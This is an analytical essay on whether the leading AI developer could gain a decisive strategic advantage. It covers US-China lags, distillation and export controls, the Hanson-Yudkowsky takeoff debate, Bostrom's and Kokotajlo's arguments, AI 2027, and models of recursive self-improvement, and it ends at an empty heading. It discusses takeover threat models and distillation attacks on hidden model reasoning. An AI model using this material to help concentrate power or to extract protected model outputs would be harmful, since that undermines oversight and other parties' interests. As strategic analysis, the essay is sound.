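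| Source of R | R | Lag from computation alone (months) | Left for distillation to explain (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's later estimate | 16 | 13.0 | 6.5 |
| Fist and colleagues | 10 | 10.8 | 4.3 |
| Federal Reserve | 5.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 |

The last row comes from Just Security, which cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at 74% and China's at 14%. Those shares cover whole countries, so they are weaker evidence about the leading laboratories than the other two estimates. But if R is 10, distillation explains only about four months.

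The actual lag is uncertain too. ChinaTalk adds about two months for models that American companies have finished but not yet released. If the true lag is 8.5 months, distillation would explain 4.5 months at R = 16 and about two at R = 10.

DeepSeek's experiments are also an imperfect guide to what a Chinese company can gain from Claude, because DeepSeek taught small models with a much larger one of its own and had all of the teacher's reasoning. A company training a frontier-sized model on a rival's answers has a harder task. But OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning and DeepSeek still followed with R1 within 130 days, which suggests that followers can manage without a teacher's reasoning. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that a teacher's outputs don't always improve a student. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to establish how much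 distillation contributes before they restrict access to models.

Other estimates are closer to IFP's. Fist and colleagues cite an industry estimate that ending distillation would add about seven months to the American lead. Saif Khan, a co-author, told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double. These figures come from a small circle of people, some of whom work at companies with a stake in the answer, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

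Since early 2025, the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* attributes this steady lag to a repeated cycle of distillation and release. But the catch-up formula also predicts a steady lag if R and g stay the same, whether or not anyone distils.

Distillation probably shortens the Chinese lag by three to six months. ChinaTalk suspects that followers gain more than IFP's figure of 6.5 months overall, because they also learn which methods work and can buy training data and practice tasks more cheaply once the data and tasks are a few months old. The 13-month figure also excludes any extra lead the leader could gain by keeping its methods secret.

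### Closing the channels in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both hide their models' full reasoning from users. In August 2026, it emerged that outsiders could still recover some of it, and both companies strengthened their defences. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic says the amount of data harvested by distillers fell by 90% to 99%, at a possible cost of 5% to 7% of its revenue. However, it expects attackers to find ways around the new measures.

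Hiding a model's reasoning also protects some skills better than others. When a model edits files and runs tests for a customer, the customer sees those actions even if the reasoning is hidden. An American company can't fully hide them from distillers without also hiding them from paying customers. ChinaTalk notes that the Alibaba campaign targeted software engineering and other long tasks, and that Chinese models are closest to the frontier in this kind of work.

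After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. The permits affect chips shipped to China, but not chips that Chinese companies use abroad. Ahmed reports tighter rules on renting chips in November, as well as a delayed release at Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai. The delay could have many causes, so it is weak evidence that the restrictions are working.

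It is too early to see whether the new defences against distillation have affected the lag. They date from August at the earliest, and developers can still use answers they collected before then. If the defences work, the first clear sign would be Chinese models of 2027 taking noticeably longer to match the American models of late 2026.

The catch-up formula gives a rough idea of how far the United States could lengthen its lead, using IFP's figures and a g of 13:

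| Channels closed | American advantage in effective computation | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6.5 |
| Distillation | 16 | 13 |
| Distillation and access to American chips | 50 to 100 | 18 to 22 |

The second row is probably a little too high, because distillation may be worth less than 6.5 months. The third row would take years to reach, since American chips already in China would keep working, and by then China would be making more of its own. Even so, Anthropic believes that closing both channels could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and Fist and colleagues mention over two years as the best case.

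About half of the United States' potential lead over China, and possibly more, therefore depends on its own decisions about who can buy its chips and how it sells access to its models. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, single out distillation as important and comparatively easy to fix. A company could completely prevent distillation of its best model by no longer selling access to it, but it would lose the revenue.

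Policy decisions such as export controls have much less effect on leads among American companies. The rivals that matched OpenAI within three and a half months are not subject to export controls, and they can buy the same chips and hire from the same pool of researchers.

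## The argument from short leads to a multipolar outcome

Many people conclude from such short leads that nobody will gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Their reasoning has three premises:

1. Leads in AI have been a matter of months.
2. Leads will stay small in terms of capability as AI advances.
3. A small lead in capability does not give the leader control over its rivals.

Therefore no developer or state is likely to gain a DSA.

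The benchmark record is evidence for premise 1. Premise 2 needs its own argument, because progress could speed up while the lead stayed at seven months, and each month would then contain far more progress. Premise 3 also needs its own argument, because a slightly better AI system might be capable of an attack that nobody else can stop. Kokotajlo (2019) rejects the conclusion, but his paraphrase of the argument includes the claim that coalitions of rivals would offset the leader's advantage.

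### Hanson's case for small, shared innovations

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated the question on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that owns tools for improving tools. It keeps its improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

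The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and dispersed. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern tools would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually build up across a large community of builders and users. Scott Alexander, a blogger who followed the debate at the time, illustrates Hanson's view in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* with the path from mechanical gears to the steam engine and the railway, where each invention gave other people something to build on.

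Hanson also listed 15 factors that affect how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others. Six of them fit AI developers well:

| Factor | Effect on the winner's margin | Example from AI since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors learn about each other's work | Smaller | DeepSeek followed o1-preview with R1 after 130 days |
| Competitors share standards and designs | Smaller | R1's worked solutions also improved Qwen and Llama models |
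| There are many competitors | Smaller over the runner-up, larger over the average | Anthropic matched GPT-5.5 Pro in 1.5 months, while Google, xAI and Meta took over four |
| Competitors have unequal resources | Larger | The US has about 16 times China's AI computing power |
| Past wins help a competitor win again | Larger | OpenAI led the ECI on 80% of days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5 |
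| Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Larger | The best ECI score rose 14 points a year with reasoning training and 6 without it |

Hanson thought that information had become much leakier over history. Our form of life seems to have eliminated all others on Earth, but farming and industry produced much smaller differences between winners and losers.

Hanson expected growth to be fast. In the future he considered most likely, emulations of human brains run on computers and do most of the work, and he guessed that their economy would double every week to month. At one doubling a month, a developer that was seven months ahead and shared nothing would be 2⁷, or 128, times as productive as its follower. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on knowledge spreading faster as growth speeds up.

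### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky expected a fast, local jump in capability, which he called "FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him defining it as an AI becoming, within weeks or hours, far smarter than anything else around and soon able to make technological advances that would take humans decades. Hanson found a takeover within a few weeks implausible. Yudkowsky replied that a week is a long time for a computer, since a single two-gigahertz processor core can carry out about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in that time.

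Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's factors but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. An AI that redesigned itself would improve its own ability to design.

A simple model shows what this feedback could do. Suppose human researchers double computing power every 18 months, so that it grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 26 months. Let t be calendar time in units of 26 months, and s the amount of time the researchers themselves experience. Computing power is then eˢ. If the researchers are programs that run on the computers they improve, they speed up as the computers do:

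ds/dt = eˢ, which gives s = −ln(C − t)

where C is a constant. Computing power is 1 ÷ (C − t), so the first doubling takes 13 months, the next six and a half, and the one after that a little over three. If two developers followed this curve separately, seven months apart, the leader would have 1.4 times the follower's computing power when the follower began and about 4.5 times as much 17 months later. Yudkowsky applied the formula only for as long as computing power would otherwise have kept growing exponentially.

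The gains also have to stay with one developer. Yudkowsky argued that AI systems of different designs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. Even two copies of the same program, on first seeing an apple, would each form their own concept of it, in effect in different languages. He argued that code improvements would face the same barrier, because a system can change its own code much more easily than it can sell the change to a system with a different design. Hanson replied that designs vary widely when a technology is new but later converge on common standards, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share their work.

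Events since 2008 support Hanson's view on sharing. The leading developers all use versions of the transformer design, and their models produce text that any other model can learn from. DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into models from Alibaba and Meta is close to the kind of trade Yudkowsky thought would be difficult.

Hanson was less accurate about how developers would build capable AI. He called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture would produce human-level intelligence, and he liked Cyc, a project to give computers a huge stock of common-sense knowledge. But language models get most of their ability from raw text. In notes on a conversation with Hanson, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2016) described a possibility closer to this, in which a few insights might let an AI learn quickly in many areas, even if the resulting system was very complex.

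According to AI Impacts, Hanson could change his mind about intelligence if he saw examples of single innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance. Reasoning training is a plausible example, but DeepSeek had a similar method within months, so a large innovation need not remain exclusive to its inventor. Yudkowsky's argument would be much stronger for a company that used its best system only for its own research.

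### Christiano's case for close rivals

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI with an enormous effect on the world, someone will build a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller effect. Many people are trying to make AI useful, so they should find and exploit each improvement as soon as they can. He called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Such a takeoff could be over in a few years, so it would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

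If a developer's productivity grows as fast as an economy that doubles every four years, a seven-month lead gives it an 11% advantage (2^(7/48) ≈ 1.11). If the doubling takes one year, the advantage is 50%. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on the debate, reconstructs why Christiano doesn't expect such a lead to be decisive. The runners-up would have AI almost as capable as the leader's, so they could defend themselves fairly well. They would also soon reach the leader's present level, though the leader would have improved further by then.

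Yudkowsky's main historical example against gradual progress is the human brain, which has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, though four chimpanzees can't do the work of one human. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a modest change in the brain could produce a large ability that had never mattered before. AI developers look for useful abilities all the time, so they are less likely to leave such a large one undeveloped. This reply is good for abilities that developers can measure and sell, but weaker for an ability that appears only once several parts work together, since there may be little to sell until the last part is in place.

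The two views can also be combined. Issawiki describes a scenario in which AI improves steadily and transforms much of the economy, then crosses a threshold of general ability and improves extremely fast. Christiano would be right about the years before the threshold and Yudkowsky about what came after it. In his note for Grace's reading group, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could lead to a DSA, especially if it surprised most of the world. He and Yudkowsky disagree much more about how likely such a change is than about its consequences.

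### Bostrom's comparison of the lead with the takeoff

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the time between the leading project and its nearest follower with the length of the takeoff. To estimate a realistic lead, he tabulated earlier races in nuclear weapons, missiles and space flight, in which the nearest follower was between a few months and a few years behind. The dates of the first tests, launches and deployments give these lags:

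| Technology | First state | Second state | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Under 1 month |
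| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

Some of these lags depend on what counts as the same achievement, just as benchmark leads do. The Soviet hydrogen bomb of 1953 used a less powerful design than the American one, and the Soviet Union didn't test a comparable bomb until November 1955, three years after the United States. The first American in space didn't go into orbit, and no American orbited the Earth until 10 months after the first Soviet cosmonaut did. The average American lead over China of seven months is well within the range of these lags.

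Bostrom reached a different conclusion for each speed of takeoff:

- In a fast takeoff, the leader almost certainly finishes before any other project begins, so it probably gains a DSA.
- In a slow takeoff, several projects probably go through the transition together, and none gets far enough ahead to overwhelm the others.
- In a moderate takeoff, either could happen.

Applying the test to a seven-month lead requires an assumption about how much a takeoff achieves. Suppose it raises a project's productivity 10,000-fold, the increase that Christiano thought a billion-dollar team would need to outcompete the world, and that the increase is exponential. When the leader finishes, its advantage over the follower is

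10,000^(lead ÷ length of takeoff)

or the full 10,000 if the takeoff is shorter than the lead.

| Length of takeoff | Follower's position when the leader finishes | Leader's advantage in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| One week | Almost seven months from starting | 10,000 times |
| One year | Five months into its takeoff | About 215 times |
| Ten years | Nine years and five months into its takeoff | 1.7 times |

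If takeoff lasted one week, even the shortest measured leads would be long enough for a decisive strategic advantage. The follower couldn't copy the leader within that week, since DeepSeek needed 130 days to follow o1-preview. In a ten-year takeoff, a 130-day delay would be less than 4% of the total, and the rivals would stay roughly level. Whether a 1.7-fold advantage could still be dangerous depends on how attack compares with defence. *The polarity problem* models this using the time an attacker needs to develop an attack, the time a defender needs to develop its defence, and how far the defender is behind.

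The exact lead matters most in the one-year case. The leader's advantage would be 15 times, instead of 215, over an American rival three and a half months behind. It would be about 4,600 times over a follower 11 months behind, which is the upper estimate of the lead for the best American models when finished. A DSA over every other state therefore looks easier to gain than a DSA over every other company.

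These figures are probably too low if progress accelerates during the takeoff. Bostrom gives an example in which a project needs nine months to get from human level to crossover, the point at which the AI system's own work drives most of its improvement, and three more to reach superintelligence. With a six-month lead, the leader reaches superintelligence three months before the follower reaches crossover. Bostrom therefore thought the leader could well gain a DSA even without a fast takeoff.

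The test assumes that the follower goes through the same takeoff at the same speed, only later. A follower that copied the leader's work during the takeoff would catch up sooner, and one that the leader sabotaged might never finish. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two researchers at Oxford, expect a slower takeoff to give competitors time to bring their own systems to the same level.

Kokotajlo's comparison with the industrial age is a version of the same test, since it scales a 30-year lead down to match a faster pace of events. He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that a key argument in the original post had an important flaw, and offered an improved version. Calculations based on his comparison, such as the 60-fold speedup needed for a six-month lead to match a 30-year one, are therefore only rough guides. They also assume that followers don't learn faster when everything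 else speeds up.

### What leads from 2023 to 2025 can predict

Premise 1 describes the past, and it supports the conclusion only if future leads resemble past ones. Even if nothing changed, the sample would be small. A rival matched each of six leading OpenAI models within three and a half months, but GPT-4 led its American rivals for almost a year. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for repeated events whose probability is unknown, gives the chance that the next lead will be short:

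(short leads + 1) ÷ (all leads + 2) = 7 ÷ 9 ≈ 78%

That leaves about one chance in five of another long lead, without any change in how developers work.

A company might stop selling a model if it expected to gain far more by using the model itself. But Christiano argues that a small group normally sells or leases its technology, because a technology is usually more useful the more widely its owner can deploy it. Grace gives the example of writing, which might have seemed to let its inventor improve faster than everyone else. Even so, the inventor probably should not have hoarded it to seize power alone. Christiano expects states at war to share technology within their alliances, which would leave at most a handful of competing factions.

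Spending could also change. Each doubling of the leader's advantage in computation would add three to five months to the lag, and some followers may eventually be unable to pay for the next increase. The change in research methods could matter most. People did most of the research behind the models of 2023 to 2025, and ideas spread between companies when people publish papers or change employers. If AI systems did the research, their improvements could stay inside one company, and a lead of months could grow.

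*Decisive Economic Advantage* similarly suggests that DeepSeek-R1 may only have blocked one route to dominance for a time, rather than proving that competitors will always converge, as many people thought.

How much short leads should change anyone's mind depends on whether the competing views predicted them. Yudkowsky's view is compatible with short leads before a takeoff. Before crossover, as Grace notes, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world should be improving at a similar pace. Bayes' rule handles this by multiplying the prior probability of each outcome by the chance of seeing short leads if that outcome is on the way, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 100%. The numbers below are only an illustration:

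| Outcome | Prior probability | Chance of short leads before takeoff | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipolar | 70% | 90% | 79% |
| DSA after a sudden takeoff | 15% | 80% | 15% |
| DSA after a gradual widening of the lead | 15% | 30% | 6% |

Short leads are fairly strong evidence against a developer gradually pulling away over many years, because in that case its lead should already have started to grow. They are almost no evidence against a DSA after a sudden takeoff. The overall probability of a DSA falls from 30% to 21%, almost entirely because the gradual route has become less likely.

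A long series of short leads isn't much stronger evidence than a single one, because the leads all arose under similar conditions, before AI did most of the research, so they can't be independent tests of what happens afterwards. Someone who treated 10 of them as independent would multiply the odds of a multipolar outcome relative to a DSA after a sudden takeoff by (0.9 ÷ 0.8)¹⁰, or 3.2, whereas a single lead would multiply them by only 1.1.

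How followers caught up is better evidence against a sudden, local takeoff than how quickly they did it. Yudkowsky expected differences in design to keep improvements from spreading, but improvements have spread easily between companies. If leads stayed short after AI had taken over much of the research, that would be even stronger evidence, because that is when he expected improvements to stay local. Even this would not rule out Issawiki's scenario, in which rivals stay close until one of them crosses the threshold.

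## How a lead of months could grow as AI speeds up research

If research speeds up, and the leader's speeds up first, the leader's advantage in capability can grow tenfold while a follower stays seven months behind. Premise 2 of the argument for a multipolar outcome, that leads in capability will stay small, therefore has to hold even when AI systems do much of the research.

### The same lag, a wider gap

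Suppose a follower repeats the leader's path τ (tau) months later. If the leader's capability at time t is x(t), the follower's is x(t − τ), and

gap = x(t) − x(t − τ)

which is simply the leader's progress over the last τ months. At today's pace of 14 ECI points a year, a lag of seven months gives a gap of about 8 points. Now suppose the leader automates its research, progresses ten times faster for a year, then runs out of easy improvements and returns to today's pace. The follower does the same thing seven months later.

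| Months since the leader sped up | Gap (ECI points) | Years of progress at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 19 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 40 | 2.8 |
| 7 to 12 | 82 | 5.8 |
| 15 | 50 | 3.6 |
| 19 | 8 | 0.6 |

The lag is seven months in every row. At its widest, the gap is 82 points, more than twice the 36 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. Nobody knows what an 82-point gap would mean in practice, because Epoch AI fits the scale to tests that current models can take. The follower's own acceleration comes too late to prevent the gap, but it limits how long the gap lasts. In this example, the leader is ahead by 40 points or more for about 13 months.

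### When leaks win

A wider gap also gives the follower more to copy, which the delayed path ignores. One way to include this is to let the follower recover a fixed share, λ (lambda), of the gap each month:

change in gap per month = d − λ × gap

Here d is the number of points the leader gains each month from its own research, minus the number the follower gains from its own. The gap shrinks when λ × gap exceeds d, and it settles at d ÷ λ.

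Suppose, for illustration, that the follower's own research is half as fast as the leader's. Then d is 0.58 points a month today, and the gap settles at 8 points if λ is about 7%. The next table shows where the gap settles once the leader's research is ten times faster.

| Follower's own research | Share of the gap leaked each month | Gap settles at (ECI points) | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
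| Ten times faster too | 7% | 82 | 7 |
| Ten times faster too | 36% | 16 | 1.4 |
| Ten times faster too | 71% | 8 | 0.7 |
| At today's pace | 7% | 155 | 13 |

The gap stays at 8 points only if leaks speed up as much as research does. If research speeds up and leaks stay at 7% a month, the gap would take almost 10 months to get halfway to its new level, so a brief burst of fast research would widen it less than the table suggests.

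If research keeps accelerating, d keeps growing, and a fixed share of leaks cannot hold the gap steady. Suppose both developers double their pace every six months, with the follower always half as fast. Over 20 months, the gap grows from 8 points to 32, while the lag falls from seven months to a little over three. Someone who tracked only the lag would wrongly conclude that the follower was catching up.

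### Kokotajlo's argument from hoarding

In a 2019 essay that AI Impacts republished, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that leaks would not keep up. He accepted Paul Christiano's expectation that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 30%.

For his historical case, Kokotajlo imagined giving states chess-style ratings for their ability to wage war. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910, giving it ten-to-one odds of winning. He pointed out that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and that small, technologically advanced countries had repeatedly beaten much larger empires. He thought no great power took over the world because several of them stayed close to the leading edge and kept one another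 in check.

People often told him that one project could get so far ahead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. He answered with a simple model of hoarding, in which every project can use all public innovations as well as its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore has more innovations to work with than any other, even if the rest of the world makes far more discoveries in total. This makes it slightly faster at finding new secrets, so its advantage grows.

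Kokotajlo thought such a project could keep its secrets long enough. AI research might become 10 to 100 times faster, but spies and disgruntled employees would still be people working in human institutions. In the equation above, d would rise a great deal and λ very little. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home despite laws against exporting it, but a whole economy leaks far more than one company, and the thieves had decades to steal it.

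Kokotajlo sketched a scenario in which the leading companies stop publishing and selling their advances, and one of them has a one-year lead that spying and leaks reduce to six months. He compared those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. That appears to be a mistake, because his own multiples give 5 to 50 years. The low end of that range is far less than the 30 years his historical argument needs.

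### Could Germany have conquered 1910?

One reader objected that the Germany of 1939 would have collapsed soon after arriving in 1910. It depended on imports, including goods from the Soviet Union that Tsarist Russia could not have supplied, and it had no large reserves of fuel or munitions. The industry of 1910 could not have made enough fuel and steel of the right quality, so the German tanks would eventually have run out of petrol. Kokotajlo answered that Germany could have taken western Europe first, or reorganised its economy within a year or two. When the reader pressed the point about supplies, Kokotajlo allowed that the objection might be right.

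The same reader mentioned Afghanistan, where American forces in 2001 faced opponents whose serious weapons dated mostly from the war of the 1980s. Despite this huge technological advantage, the American invasion ended in political defeat. Another reader noted that an AI company with a secret lead is more like a single firm from the future than a whole country from the future.

These objections weaken the estimate that 30 years would be enough, because an advanced actor still needs suppliers who are not advanced. They don't affect the mechanism by which a lead could grow, but Kokotajlo himself found a problem with that mechanism.

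### The flaw in the argument

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explained that he had confused two measures of a lead: the number of ideas the leader has and the follower lacks, and the time the follower will need to get them. If everybody innovates ten times faster, a three-year lead requires ten times as many secret ideas.

He compared two projects that keep all their discoveries to themselves to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. On this delayed path, the distance between them grows but the lead stays at three seconds. But real projects also use public discoveries. Suppose the leader produces 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90% from public discoveries. In the analogy, 90% of its acceleration then comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, so the distance grows only a little and the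 lead in time shrinks greatly.

Suppose the leader speeds up tenfold, to 140 ECI points a year, but only 10% of that progress is its own and the follower gains only the public share. After seven months, the gap has grown from 8 points to 16, compared with 82 on the delayed path, but the follower's lag has fallen from seven months to six weeks.

Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong. He had assumed that a project could hold a lead of 0.3 to 3 years throughout a takeoff, but progress that everyone shares automatically shortens such a lead. In the discussion below the review, he said the corrected argument pointed to almost the opposite conclusion, at least for a takeoff spread across many projects.

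He still thought a DSA was possible. He thought a single corporation could probably achieve one if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also still expected, with less confidence, that a DSA was more likely this time than in earlier accelerations, because leaks would not speed up as much as AI. When a reader suggested that the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than on the lead in time, he agreed that a model built that way might be better.

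It seems right to measure a lead by the capabilities a rival lacks, since those are what the rival cannot counter. On that view, a shorter lead in time does not harm the leader, and what matters is how much of the faster progress stays in-house. Much of it now reaches rivals, as R1's 130-day lag behind o1-preview showed. The share kept in-house could rise quickly if the new researchers were copies of a model that only one company could run.

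### The two projects in AI 2027

Kokotajlo later helped to write a detailed scenario of that kind, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). In it, the competitors of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, are three to nine months behind. China's best company, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026, when China has 12% of the world's AI computing power. Both lags are close to the real ones, although the fastest American rivals have usually caught up in less than three and a half months.

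OpenBrain trains its models above all to help with AI research. The scenario's measure of this help is a progress multiplier, the number of weeks of ordinary research on algorithms that the company completes in one week. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, later reaches 2, and is 3 in January 2027. By then, every researcher manages a team of AI agents. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress in the scenario, and growth in computation accounts for the rest, so a multiplier of 3 only doubles the overall pace. At that pace, a six-month lag would equal 14 ECI points instead of 7.

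China responds by merging its AI research into one project around DeepCent, which gets almost half of the country's AI computing power and most of its new chips. It still falls behind on algorithms because its own AI researchers are weaker. (The forecasters have since explained that 2027 was the single most likely year in their view, and that their median dates were somewhat later.)

A much larger multiplier could not last indefinitely. According to the scenario's background notes, if AI made research 100 times faster, work that would have taken people five to 10 years would take 18 to 37 days, and then the same diminishing returns would set in. A leader several months ahead could therefore exhaust the method's gains before a follower reached the point where the leader began.

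### How strong the feedback would have to be

The feedback loop in which AI improves AI software could favour a single company most, because better training methods need no new factories. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate about a 50% chance that this loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself once AI does all the research. Their estimate leaves aside obstacles such as regulation.

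The answer depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles when research input doubles. Suppose AI researchers become twice as productive whenever software becomes twice as efficient. Each doubling then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the research goes twice as fast, so

time for this doubling = time for the previous one × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

Davidson and colleagues cite a central estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. At 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, so the acceleration dies out.

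An r only slightly above 1 can turn a seven-month lead into a large gap in capability. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could become about 10¹³ times as efficient before reaching physical limits, which is 43 doublings. If the first doubling takes four months and r is 1.2, the leader reaches those limits in about three years. A follower seven months behind on the same path has completed only 14 doublings by then. By their conversion, the missing 29 doublings equal almost three jumps in capability the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If r were exactly 1, the follower would always be less than two doublings behind.

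The example exaggerates, because its last doublings take about a day each, while a new leading model takes about three months to train. Fine-tuning is much quicker, so some improvements could still arrive sooner. If the software loop were too weak, progress could accelerate only with better chips or more of them. New chip designs take many months to reach mass production and new factories take years to build, so a lead of seven months would matter less. More countries would also have a share in the result, since the chip supply chain runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

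### Whether the feedback is strong enough today

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated the strength of the present loop. They asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips, which requires that

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They set it to 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5 ECI points for every 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The middle term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, which means that a model one ECI point better has to raise the company's research productivity by more than 15%.

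To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, or about 60% of what a self-sustaining acceleration would need. They think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, but that the benefit per point has been rising.

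The result is sensitive to the inputs. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency covers only pre-training. With the newer estimate of tenfold and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to 7% per point, and 9% would pass it. But other surveyed technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain works out to 4% per point, below either threshold. Research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation running AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

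So the feedback is probably too weak at the moment, but not by a margin that anyone should rely on. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, two of the economists who wrote the paper call the calculation a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Anthropic's own figures sound more dramatic. *When AI builds itself* describes the company's staff going from writing all their code by hand to using agents that write and edit entire files. The amount of code each engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

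Progress at the frontier has not sped up to match. On Epoch AI's scores, the best model gained 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The extra code had not led to a sustained doubling of the pace by then, though the record is too short to rule out the 25% speed-up that AI 2027 implies for early 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, which would mean a gain of about 25 points a year since June, even after allowing a point for Epoch AI's new method. That would be a striking change if it continued, but it depends on one new model.

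A steady pace on benchmarks also doesn't rule out that AI progress has begun to amplify itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI self-improvement with a reproduction number like the one used for epidemics. The number compares how much each improvement helps to produce the next with how quickly research gets harder, and progress amplifies itself when the number is above 1. Just above 1, the amplification is so slow at first that it looks like ordinary progress, so a company could be in this state for some time before benchmarks showed it.

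### Limited computation

AI researchers still need chips for their experiments. If a share w of research time goes on experiments that AI can't speed up, and AI makes the rest s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

If w is one-half and s is 10, research becomes only 1.8 times faster, and a lag of seven months corresponds to 15 ECI points instead of 82. Research can become ten times faster only if experiments take up less than a tenth of the time. The value of w is unknown. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure how far researchers can substitute for experimental computation, and it was inconclusive.

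The easy improvements may also run out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples and so far takes only the low-hanging ones. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity. However capable AI becomes, it can at most double that code's efficiency. They also think AI may speed up work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, well before other work. A leader could then have a very large advantage in a few fields and an ordinary one in the rest.

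Scarce computing power is the best reason to doubt a tenfold speed-up. It would make the gap between leader and followers grow more slowly, but it would also make that gap harder to close. If chips limit the pace of research, a country with 10 to 16 times as many of them keeps an advantage even if its methods leak.

### Followers who accelerate too

Followers will have their own AI researchers. If they sell or publish their improvements, the whole field could speed up together, which Kokotajlo compares to a strong wind. Burtsev shows that sharing can create an acceleration that no laboratory could produce alone. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 further improvements at that laboratory and 0.4 at the other. The total of 1.1 is above the 1 needed for acceleration, which neither laboratory would reach by itself.

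In Burtsev's simulations, an open network of three developers went from human-level AI to far beyond it in 2.8 years. Three closed laboratories took 6.1 years, despite putting in more research effort (the network's was 20% lower), and the gaps between them widened. Burtsev chose all the parameters for illustration and gave the leading closed laboratory the strongest internal feedback, so the widening is partly an assumption. A company that doesn't share its discoveries may also miss some of the acceleration. It gains on its rivals only if its internal feedback is strong enough to make up for what it no longer gets from them.

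### Theft

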